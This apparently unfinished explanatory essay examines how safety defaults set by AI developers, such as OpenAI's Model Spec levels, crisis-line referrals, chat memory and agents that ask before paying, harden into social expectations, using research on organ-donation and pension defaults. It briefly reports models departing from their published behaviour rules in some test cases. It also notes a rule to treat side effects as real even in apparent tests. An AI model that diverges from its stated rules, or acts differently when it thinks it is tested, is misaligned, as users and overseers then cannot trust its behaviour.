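# How safety defaults chosen by AI developers harden into social expectations

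## What a safety default is, and when it has become a social expectation

A safety default is a protective setting that applies when a person makes no choice, and that somebody can still change. Encryption on the web shows how one can become a social expectation. In July 2008 Google let Gmail users encrypt their whole session, where before only the login page was encrypted by default. It left the new setting off because encryption could slow the mail down. In January 2010 Google turned it on for everyone but let people turn it off, and in March 2014 it removed the choice. By the summer of 2018 Google's Chrome browser was showing the words "Not secure" beside the address of every unencrypted web page, and a site owner who had not set up encryption now looked careless.

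For each product, companies that build AI systems choose settings such as whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, whether it answers a message about suicide with a helpline number, and whether an agent (a model that takes actions, such as sending email or paying bills) asks before it acts. Most people leave these settings alone, so one company's choice can become general practice without much discussion. People may then come to see the setting as normal and later as an obligation, and legislators sometimes write it into law.

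A default is the setting or behaviour that applies when nobody makes a choice. It is a safety default if it aims to reduce harm and a user, a parent, a business customer or the developer can change it. A restriction that no user or business customer can change is a fixed rule for them rather than a default, though it may have begun as one, as Gmail's encryption did. A protection is opt-in if it stays off until someone switches it on, as Gmail's encryption did in 2008, and opt-out if it stays on until someone switches it off, as it did in 2010. Designers can also set no default and require people to choose before they continue, which is called an active choice. For example, a phone may require its owner to answer yes or no to location sharing before setup can finish.

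The labels "opt-in" and "opt-out" are easy to apply to the wrong thing. If a chatbot stores personal details until the user objects, its memory is opt-out and its privacy protection is opt-in.

### The layers of an AI default

The default in Gmail was a single switch in a menu, but a chatbot's default behaviour comes from at least five places. One company, the developer, may build the model while another, the deployer, offers it in a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT.

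| Layer | Who sets it | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The developer, through training | The developer, by training again; deployers and users can steer it within limits | Nobody directly; people infer it from the model's answers |
| Published rules | The developer | The developer, in a new version; some rules let deployers or users override them | Anyone |
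| Deployer's settings | The company offering the product | That company, within the developer's rules | The deployer, and often not the user |
| User's settings | The developer or deployer picks the starting position | The user, or sometimes a parent | The user, if they look |
| Account category (for example "under 18") | The company, from a stated age or from age prediction | The company; the user can at most contest it | The company; a user may notice only that the answers have changed |

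Age prediction, in the last row, means using account data and behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. ChatGPT's protections for teenagers depend on it.

The published rules are the easiest layer to study. Since 2024, OpenAI has issued a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which mainly ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 version distinguished five levels (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by user traits such as age, but deployers and users can't override them. Rules at these two levels are fixed. The next two levels are defaults. A deployer can override developer-level defaults (OpenAI calls its business customers "developers"), and either a deployer or a user can override user-level defaults with an explicit instruction.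 Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate thereby waives the guideline against swearing.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points" that let people predict what a model will do without writing instructions for every occasion. Some defaults are harder to shift than others. A model can adapt its tone to the conversation without saying so, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks, so that the person knows something has changed.

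On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The first, which it calls the foundation, is being faithful to what people intend. The others are limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models which "take more consequential actions in the world" need judgment for situations that their instructions do not cover. The system of defaults barely changed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults which users and deployers can change. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed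 style guidance but kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can ask the model to argue from one perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI gave deployers broad latitude partly on the theory that those who restrict their users too heavily will lose out in an open market. That is plausible while customers mainly resent restrictions, but it could stop being true as a default hardens into a social expectation. Once customers have begun to blame products for lacking a protection, competition pushes deployers to add more of it, even those whose users don't need it.

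Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its intentions in *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls "the final authority on our vision for Claude". It wrote the document primarily for the model, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. A few hard constraints are fixed rules, such as the one Fortune (2026) cites against meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. For much of the rest, Anthropic offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values and across three "principals": the company, the "operators" (deployers who build on its models) and the end users. It may add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice. The document covers only "our mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

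Mowshowitz sees the contrast between the two companies as one between rules and character, and thinks the October revision widened it. Outsiders can notice when a company changes a rule that has a level and a dated version, but they have to test for a default that emerges from a model's judgment because there is less of a record of it.

Testing is necessary in either case, because written rules and trained behaviour diverge. OpenAI concedes in the current Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, by the German technology writer Cornelißen (2026), puts this line near the top of its advice to companies. Training can lag behind a new version of the Spec, or teach something that nobody intended. In spring 2026 OpenAI published results from test scenarios built to cover the Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5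 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover tone and personality as well as safety, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% of non-compliant cases is not a rate of dangerous failures. But people form their idea of what the chatbot normally does from behaviour that departs fairly often from the published default.

The deployer's layer is even harder to see. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may not know a deployer's instructions exist. Deployers, in turn, may not know about the system messages that OpenAI inserts. The company promised that customization in its own consumer products would never override anything above the guideline level. It encouraged business customers to follow the same principle but did not require them to. A person can therefore use the same model in two apps with different defaults and have no way to tell which company chose which defaults.

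### Expectations about what others do and what others think

Whether a default has become a social expectation depends on what people believe about each other, so it can't be determined by counting settings. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most usable account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2017). She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough others in their circle follow it. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough others think they ought to follow it and may blame or punish them if they don't. Either belief can be mistaken. Someone who learned that the others had stopped following the rule, or had stopped caring whether people followed it, would feel free to stop too.

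That condition distinguishes norms from habits, conventions and laws. A woman who keeps a search filter on because she dislikes surprises, and would do so whatever her friends did, has a habit. Designers follow a convention when they put settings behind a gear-shaped icon because other designers do and a different symbol would confuse people. The convention depends on empirical expectations alone. A designer who departs from it mostly harms his own product, and nobody feels wronged. A law has an official source and an official penalty, and it can exist where hardly anyone obeys it or approves of it.

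When the two kinds of expectation conflict, people seem to be influenced more by what others do than by what others think should be done. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao tested this in *Do the Right Thing: But Only If Others Do So* (2009) with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. They told players what earlier participants had done, or what earlier participants thought one should do. When these messages conflicted, players tended to follow what others had done. A laboratory game about sharing money is quite different from software settings, but the result gives a reason to think that a protection that experts praise and most products lack will not easily become an expectation.

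Applying this account to safety defaults requires separating two possible norms. One is that companies should ship the product with the protection on, and the other is that users, or parents, should leave it on. A company that sets a default has made a decision, possibly with its rivals and critics in mind, but a user who never opened the menu has not. A filter could be running on ninety per cent of accounts even if none of their owners held the conditional preference that Bicchieri describes, so high retention of a default is weak evidence of a norm among users. Better evidence comes from asking people what they think others do and approve of, and how they would judge someone who turned the protection off.

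A product's safety default has become a social expectation when people believe that products of that kind generally have it and that other people think they should.

### Five steps of hardening

A default hardens when it goes from being one setting among several to something that people expect and blame others for lacking. This happens in five steps, each with a sign that an outsider can look for.

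1. Optional tool: the protection exists and stays off until someone finds it. The sign is a switch in a menu, usually with a help page on where to look.
2. Default: the protection applies without anyone asking for it. To check, open a new account and touch nothing.
3. Common practice: most comparable products come with the protection on, and most people leave it on. The sign is a count across products. Empirical expectations can form here, provided that people can see the practice or hear about it.
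4. Expected practice: people blame a company that lacks the protection, and companies know they will. The sign is who has to explain themselves. A firm that drops the setting gives reasons or apologises, while a firm that keeps it needs no reasons. The protection now belongs to the baseline, the level that people take for granted and measure departures against.
5. Legal duty: a statute, a regulator or a court obliges companies to provide the protection. The sign is a text with a penalty behind it. The duty may be a mandated default, which someone can still change, or a fixed rule.

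A default can stop at any step or fall back, as OpenAI's style rules did in October 2026 when the company retired most of them. It can also skip steps. Legislators may impose a protection that few products have, and Google made Gmail's encryption a fixed rule without any statute requiring it. The step from common to expected practice is the most important to watch, because a count of products cannot show that people expect a setting when plenty of widespread settings would not be missed.

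### Four hard cases

By these definitions, refusing to help build a weapon of mass destruction is a fixed rule rather than a default. OpenAI lists the creation of biological and nuclear weapons among its red lines for every deployment, and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in 2026. Anthropic makes the refusal a hard constraint. Users and deployers cannot switch off either rule; only the developer could, by changing its rules and training. People strongly expect models to refuse, but that expectation did not grow out of a setting they got used to, since no company began by offering the refusal as an option. The refusal may not even be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because a developer that would keep refusing after every rival had given in is following an unconditional moral rule. Public anger at a chatbot that helped with such a weapon would therefore be poor evidence that defaults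 harden into social expectations.

A crisis-line referral is harder to classify, because the same sentence can be at different steps in different products. In 2025 OpenAI committed itself to "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, which surely covers a helpline number, but it only encouraged deployers to do the same. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, a company that runs a companion chatbot must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The referral is a legal duty for a companion app with Californian users but may be no more than a default in a coding assistant, so anyone who claims that crisis referral has hardened has to specify the kind of product and the place.

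Chat memory that is switched on by default is not a safety default, because it exists for convenience and adds a privacy risk. The protective setting is off, and the user has to find it. Memory is also a feature of the product, and OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. The safety defaults govern how the model uses what is stored. In the current Spec, as Cornelißen quotes it, the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". If a user once told the chatbot that she was pregnant, a draft message to her colleagues must not reveal it. Memory itself could also harden into a social expectation. People who are used to a chatbot that remembers details about them may come to treat forgetting as a fault and blame the company for it. Any default that people rely on can harden in this way, so hardening does not prove that a default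 protects anyone.

The remaining example is the agent that asks before it spends money. This is a safety default in the full sense, because it guards against loss and a user can waive it. It is related to the Spec's general rule on controlling side effects, which are consequences beyond what the user asked for, such as an unplanned charge. In October 2026 OpenAI moved that rule from root level to user level, which formally changed it from a fixed rule to a default. Mowshowitz regretted the move but relayed an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already authorise. At root level, OpenAI now tells the model to "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even in what looks like a test.

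The written default is also more complicated than "always ask". Cornelißen reports an example from the Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically and checks with the user only when the payee's bank details have changed. Users may well assume a simpler rule, that the agent asks before it spends. If so, that assumption could harden into a social expectation of a protection the developer never promised, and the first sign would be a dispute over a payment that the agent's instructions allowed.

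## How strongly defaults hold people, and why

A default can become common practice only if most people leave it alone. The default effect is the rise in an option's share that comes from making it the default. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people who have to opt in with people who have to opt out. The two best-known studies concern organ donation and pensions rather than software.

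### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up. Another read that residents were donors unless they objected, and a third had to choose with no default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 42% agreed to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when they had to choose. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap.

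Johnson and Goldstein then looked at real consent rates in Europe. In four opt-in countries, the rate ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, where the government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register. Among the opt-out countries, Sweden had the lowest rate, at 86%, and most were above 99%.

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied new employees who were enrolled in a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, unless they declined. About 86% took part, compared with about half of those who had to sign up. Many also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, although few employees hired earlier had chosen that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees reading the default as investment advice.

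Congress has since made automatic enrolment a mandated default: most 401(k) plans set up after December 2022 must enrol employees, who can still opt out.

### How large the effect is on average

In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues pooled every comparison of opt-in with opt-out they could find up to May 2017, which gave them 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), meaning that the default moved choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread. Where the choice was a plain yes or no, the default raised an option's share by an average of 27 percentage points. That is a large effect for such a small change, but much smaller than the gap between European consent rates.

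The effect of defaults varied widely around this average. Forty-six of the 58 results were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people ended up with an option once it became the default. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. White and colleagues describe one reversal, in which researchers asked parents about vaccinating their sons against the human papillomavirus. Uptake was 75% when parents had to opt in and 52% when they had to opt out.

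Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and probably worse for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues guessed that this was because people care less about consumer purchases. Their Behavioral Scientist article, *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, gives the example of search engines, which few people feel strongly about. Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers, which it would have little reason to do if users readily switched.

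Defaults may also hold people more strongly when they decide quickly. White and colleagues asked people whether they would give a small payment to charity, and varied the default and the time available, which was only two seconds in some conditions. The default had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. Two earlier studies had found that time made no difference, which White and colleagues attribute to a lack of very fast decisions in those studies. The sum in the first of the new experiments was ten cents, so the result may not carry over to more important choices. Still, it suggests that a default on a setup screen, which people click through to reach the product, will hold more of them than one that a parent sits down to consider.

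### Endorsement, ease and endowment

Psychologists offer three main explanations of the default effect, and more than one can operate at once.

Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation, as the new employees did when they treated their default pension fund as advice. If this explanation is right, a default should lose force when people distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment that found this.

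Ease means that keeping the default takes no effort. Someone who leaves it has to find the setting, understand it, decide, and sometimes fill out paperwork. Chile made its organ donation default harder to leave without changing the default itself. People could once refuse donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarized statement.

Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have. They then judge the alternative by what they would lose by switching, and losses tend to weigh more than gains of the same size. In one study, merely labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive.

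To compare the three mechanisms, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment. Scores for ease made no detectable difference.

Effort may still matter, because few of the studies varied it by much and nearly all of them made switching simple, so the analysis had little chance of detecting its influence. The coders also had to guess what participants were thinking, and their agreement was only moderate for endorsement and ease. The result for endowment weakened to borderline significance under a stricter statistical method. Endorsement therefore has the best support of the three. If people keep a setting because they take it as advice, a default influences what they believe as well as what they do.

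### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers and journals tend to publish striking results and not failures, which makes effects look larger than they are. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found, if anything, the reverse. They estimated that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimated results for those studies raised d to 0.80. They advised caution, because such checks can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

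A broader dispute in 2022 concerned "nudges", which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues had combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that averages over several models of publication bias, and the figure fell to 0.04. A second team, led by Barnabás Szászi, estimated −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

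Neither number is an estimate for defaults alone. Mertens and colleagues grouped defaults with other changes to how options are arranged, and called the group "structure". For that group, Maier and colleagues lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12, with plausible values from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23. The title of their letter is a fair summary for reminders and information, but too strong for defaults.

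In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. They read the studies with the most extreme results and found almost nothing in common among them. The largest effect on food choice, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served some customers 50% more pasta, and those customers ate more. One of that study's researchers told the bloggers that it had not involved a nudge at all. Averaging its result with that of a study of menu layout gives a number that is no use for predicting either effect. Simmons and colleagues also argued that publication bias can make the effects of defaults look smaller than they are, since few researchers will publish an effect that everybody expects.

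In their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies were important. Simmons and colleagues thought the reply missed the point, because a statistical model can allow for effects that vary but not for studies that measure different things.

Simmons and colleagues make the stronger argument about defaults. A corrected average for all nudges is a poor reason to doubt that people stay enrolled in a pension. But their objection also applies to the 0.68, which averages results for light bulbs and organ donation, so that figure is not a sound basis for predicting what a particular software setting will do. Publication bias remains a concern in neighbouring fields. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the research on climate-related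 behaviour for this bias and found no remaining evidence of an effect.

### Automatic saving after several years

Even when a default clearly changes people's first choice, its effect on the outcome can shrink over time. James Choi and David Laibson, who wrote some of the early papers on automatic saving, estimated a smaller effect when they returned to the subject two decades later.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Under automatic escalation, an employee's saving rate rises every year unless the employee objects. The researchers compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. The policies raised saving by 2.6% of income when calculated in the older way, but by 0.6% when the researchers followed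 the money for longer.

The study gives four reasons why automatic enrollment and automatic contribution increases added less to employees' savings than expected. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically raised their own contributions over the years and closed much of the gap. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first yearly increase in their contributions and 29% the third, while earlier research had suggested 85%. Some employees changed jobs before their employer's contributions became theirs to keep. People who left a firm withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

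Nine firms is a small sample, and at Vanguard, a large investment company that runs many such plans, about 63% of employees accepted the increase. Using that rate raised the estimates somewhat but left them far below the old ones. The early studies were right that automatic enrolment gets people into the plan, but they overstated how much it adds to their wealth. People can also lose a protective software setting when they replace phones, open second accounts or move to rival products, so the share of new users who keep it in their first week may be a poor guide to how many still have it after three years.

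### Real registrations, and what follows from them

Most organ donation experiments, including Johnson and Goldstein's, asked people what they would do. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, connected their software to the Massachusetts donor registry, so the 1,043 participants were changing their real status. Some could tick a box to register. Others had to make an active choice, answering yes or no before they could continue.

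In the 2003 experiment, 79% of people agreed when they had to make an active choice, compared with 42% under opt-in. Kessler and Roth found no such difference. Among the 377 people in their experiment who were not yet registered, those who had to answer yes or no signed up two to four percentage points less often than those given opt-in, a difference that could easily have been chance. The experiment was too small to detect a gap of under about 14 points, but it was large enough to detect the 37-point gap found in 2003. Kessler and Roth also collected records from state licensing offices. California and New York had switched from a tick-box to a yes-or-no question, and Hawaii had switched the other way. Across the three states, the effect of changing the question was close to zero.

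Kessler and Roth did not test an opt-out system, because American law requires donors to give positive consent. Their experiment therefore does not refute default effects, although people sometimes cite it as a refutation. It does undermine the hope that forcing people to answer would reveal a large hidden majority of donors, and the habit of trusting hypothetical choices. Asking people again raised registration far more than rewording the question did. Of those who arrived unregistered, 27% signed up, although all of them had been through the licensing office before without registering there. Fewer than 1% of existing donors withdrew. Some people who appear to have decided against registering simply haven't been asked recently.

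Registering as a donor does not guarantee a transplant. In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) distinguish the share of people who consent, the share of eligible people whose organs surgeons remove, and the share of patients who receive an organ. The numbers fall at each stage. After allowing for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein found that opt-out countries had about 16% more actual donors, a modest gain compared with the difference of about 60 percentage points in consent. Families can refuse, and they may be more likely to do so under opt-out, where a relative who never opted out might have agreed or might simply not have acted. Hospitals also need the staff and equipment to act in time.

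Most of the international comparisons that Steffel and colleagues reviewed favour opt-out organ donation, though several found no clear difference. In Chile, the rate of deceased donors fell by 29% and family refusals rose after the country switched to opt-out in 2010, but the study that reported this covered only two years and did not account for other trends. In a British experiment with 4,005 adults, many more people went to the registration site when a box was pre-ticked, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed the form.

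An opt-out policy may also change behaviour that it does not cover. *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2024) compared seven countries that adopted an opt-out policy for organ donation between 2000 and 2019 with 26 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 2.79 per million people, or 18%. Living donors, who mostly give a kidney, fell by 3.56 per million, or 62%, which left no measurable gain in the total. In an accompanying survey, people in opt-out Austria were more likely than people in opt-in Germany to think there were already enough organs, and less willing to donate to anyone outside their close family.

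The 62% figure is uncertain because it rests on only seven countries, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about seven living donors per million to almost no loss. The mechanism is still plausible, and it could also apply to safety defaults if people who assume a product already protects them take fewer precautions themselves.

### Companies that want people to switch

Employers had no strong reason to talk new staff out of their pensions. But a default can fail when the company that administers it loses money from it, as the law professor Lauren Willis showed in *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults* (2013). White and colleagues list her work among the recent evidence of defaults that failed.

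Her main case is overdraft fees. In 2010 the Federal Reserve made protection the default by barring American banks from charging a fee for covering a debit-card purchase or cash withdrawal that a customer could not afford, unless the customer had opted in. Banks earned a great deal from those fees, so they urged customers to opt in through letters, prompts at cash machines and conversations in branches. Staff could present the choice as keeping a service rather than accepting a charge. Many customers agreed, and those who overdrew most often, whom the rule was mainly meant to protect, were especially likely to.

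A company that wants people to abandon a default can use each of the three reasons they usually keep it. It can make switching easier than staying, recommend switching, and describe the alternative as something the customer is about to lose. Willis concluded that a default is unreliable when a firm opposes it and can reach the people it covers, and those people find the choice confusing and have no settled preference. These conditions apply to much consumer software. A developer that earns more when people share data or stay longer can leave a protective default formally in place but repeatedly prompt users to change it, which regulators will miss if they check only the initial setting.

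### What uptake reveals about preference

Many people can end up with a setting that few of them want, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose an app offers a restriction, such as a filter. Let s be the share of users who never touch the setting, and a the share of the others who want the restriction on.

Under opt-in, the restriction is on only for people who both act and want it, who make up (1 − s)a of all users. Under opt-out, it is also on for everyone who never touches the setting, for a total of s + (1 − s)a. The difference is s, the share of people who do nothing, so the size of the default effect doesn't depend on users' preferences.

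Suppose 90% of users never open the menu (s = 0.9) and 30% of the rest want the filter (a = 0.3). Under opt-in, 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of users have it on. Under opt-out, 90% + 3% = 93% do. A company could report that 93% of its users keep the filter, while a critic could report that 97% of the same users go without it when they have to turn it on themselves.

| Share of active users who want the restriction (a) | On under opt-in | On under opt-out | On if everyone had to choose* |
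|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 30% | 3% | 93% | 30% |
| 70% | 7% | 97% | 70% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

*\*With s = 0.9, and supposing that people who never touch the setting would choose as the others do.*

With this many passive users, uptake under opt-out cannot fall below 90% even if every active user rejects the restriction. High uptake is therefore weak evidence of preference. The active users' choices are better evidence, and in the example seven in ten of them turned the filter off.

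Subtracting the opt-in rate from the opt-out rate gives s, the share of people who passively keep the default. Dividing the opt-in rate by 1 − s gives a, the share of everyone else who agree. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment the rates were 42% under opt-in and 82% under opt-out, so s is 0.40 and a is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 70%. When everybody had to choose, 79% agreed, which would require more than nine in ten of the passive people to say yes. They may have been keener than the rest, but with only about fifty people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance, or to the opt-in default putting some people off.

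The formula rests on assumptions that the research gives reason to doubt.

- It takes a to be the same under both defaults. If people read the default as advice or feel that they already own it, some of them will come to want it, and a will be higher under opt-out.
- It takes s to be the same as well, although turning a protection off may be harder than turning it on. The formula also makes a negative effect impossible, so the vaccine study, where opt-out lowered uptake, must break one of these two assumptions.
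- It supposes that active users get what they want. Confusing menus and the kind of persuasion Willis described both interfere with that.
- It describes a single moment. Choi and colleagues found that people who begin on different defaults drift towards each other over the years.

The value of 0.9 is illustrative. The average gap of 27 points in the meta-analysis corresponds to an s of about 0.27, though participants in an experiment are shown the question and the owner of a new phone usually isn't.

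### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

In August 2025, OpenAI changed a default for all ChatGPT users. Until then, people who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to pick one from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". With GPT-5, OpenAI added a router that selects a model for each request. Altman soon reported that the daily share of free users using a reasoning model had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, took the figures as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o, the previous default model.

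The direction fits the rest of the research. Hardly any free users had sought out the stronger models, though many must have had questions that would have benefited from them. Even among paying users, only 7% had.

This was not a clean experiment, because too much changed in the same few days. The reasoning models were new, and a heavily publicised launch drew people to try them. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI also repaired faulty routing, raised usage limits and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after complaints. OpenAI had no comparison group that kept the old menu. Altman's figures do not separate people whom the router sent to a reasoning model from people who asked for one, and they come from the first days after the launch, when curiosity was highest.

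The router also differs from the defaults in the older studies because it decides separately for each message, whereas a pension default puts everyone in the same position. The rise to 7% therefore reflects both OpenAI's judgment about which questions should get more computation and users' willingness to accept that judgment. The formula does not apply directly, and nobody can calculate s from these numbers.

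OpenAI could measure s for its safety settings without much difficulty. It would randomly assign new adult accounts one of two defaults for a setting where either option is acceptably safe, then count how many people had changed the setting after a week and after a year. It would also need to record how often the product had prompted them to switch.

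## How people read a default as what is normal and right

A default hardens only if people go from having the setting to believing that others expect it. The argument that a default can bring this about has four premises:

1. A default makes a behaviour common.
2. People infer that whoever set the default recommends it.
3. People come to see what is common and recommended as what one ought to do.
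4. People then notice those who depart from it, and blame them.

Researchers have tested each premise, mostly in studies of organ donation and small gifts of money. They have good evidence that people read defaults as recommendations, weaker evidence that people infer what is right from what is normal, and very little evidence about blame.

### What people assume others do

Research on default effects supports the claim that defaults make behaviour common, at least where people have no strong view and nobody is urging them to switch. But users rarely see each other's settings, so a practice can be common without anyone knowing it, and users can form an empirical expectation only by guessing what others do.

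People's guesses about what others do tend to follow the default. Ferguson, Shichman and Tan surveyed people about organ donor registers in *When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default* (2020). Respondents thought that about 73% of people would stay on the register under an opt-out system and that about 30% would join it under opt-in. Someone who finds a filter already running in a new app could likewise conclude that most other users have it on, which will often be true.

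### Reading the default as advice

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who were more willing to donate their own organs were also more likely to think that others should donate and that donation should be the default, so a default was evidence of its setter's views. In other experiments, participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen and inferred from it both the policymaker's personal preference and his or her view of what others should do.

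*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* later reported a preregistered replication of three of these experiments with 602 Americans, which found the same pattern. The study also added a condition in which the policymaker set no default. Participants drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude even then, and they saw not enrolling people by default as closer to having no default than enrolling them by default was. If this holds for software, users will read a protection that is switched on by default as advice, but may read little into one that is switched off. For example, Gmail's encryption was off by default in 2008, but probably few users thought Google was advising them against it.

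Reading a default as advice makes sense only if people choose defaults to steer others. Zlatev and colleagues (2017) questioned whether they do. They found that participants who wanted to influence someone picked the more effective default no more often than chance. McKenzie, Leong and Sher disputed this "default neglect" in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* (2020) and found that people can set defaults to suit their goals. Software companies surely can, but their goals may have little to do with the user's good. Google left Gmail's encryption off by default for speed, so anyone who took the setting as security advice misread it.

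Even in the pension case, only some people keep the default because they take it as a recommendation. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) cites a field study in which about a third of the employees who stayed in the default retirement plan said they did so because they believed it was the recommended one.

### Distrust and backlash

Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox argue that people faced with a choice engage in "social sensemaking", in which they ask why someone arranged the options that way and what their own choice will tell others about them. The answers can strengthen a default's effect or cancel it.

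Small changes in how options are presented can affect what people choose. One well-known programme raised retirement saving by letting employees commit to saving more in future, but it offered this only to people who had already declined to start immediately. When John Beshears and colleagues offered immediate and delayed saving side by side, contributions fell. Krijnen and colleagues suggest that employees may have taken the offer of a delay as a sign that their employer did not think saving was urgent, and a follow-up experiment supported this explanation. A "remind me later" button beside a safety setting could likewise lead users to think the setting is not urgent.

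People who distrust whoever set a default may ignore the advice it implies or do the opposite. A customer who thinks a seller is pushing an expensive upgrade will probably reject one that is preselected. Krijnen and colleagues report several laboratory and field studies in which defaults from distrusted sources failed or backfired. Many people distrust technology companies, so an AI developer cannot count on as much deference as an employer that runs a pension plan.

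People may also resist a default because they feel that someone is taking a choice away from them, which psychologists call reactance. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament narrowly passed a bill to make organ donation opt-out. The next month, before the bill had become law, roughly 40 times as many people as usual registered as non-donors, including some who had earlier agreed to donate. Refusals also rose in Virginia and Texas in the early 1990s after the states began requiring drivers to say whether they would donate, so people can resent having to choose as well as being given a default.

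The Dutch spike was temporary, and the country switched to opt-out in July 2020. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* that the number of deceased donors then rose by 1.6 per million people, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The protest did not lead to a visible fall in donors.

People's statements about what they would do in protest may be an even worse guide to how they would act. Donor Alliance (2020), an American organ donation organisation that argues against opt-out, cites a 2019 national survey in which 34% of respondents said they would opt out if the United States adopted such a system. In Austria, which has had one for decades, about 99.5% of people are registered as donors. Americans may trust their government less than Austrians do, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

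Reactance therefore seems to be strongest when a change is new and well publicised. A company that switches on a protection in a routine update will provoke less reactance. But users who do not notice the change cannot take it as a recommendation, so a quiet default may spread widely without establishing a norm.

### From "is" to "ought"

Everett, Caviola and colleagues (2015) asked in *Doing good by doing nothing?* whether defaults influence people through perceived norms. They paid Americans 50 cents for an online task and offered a 50-cent bonus, which by default went either to charity or to the participant. After participants had chosen, the researchers asked them what share of others would donate (an empirical expectation) and how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "most people believe that others should donate" (close to a normative expectation).

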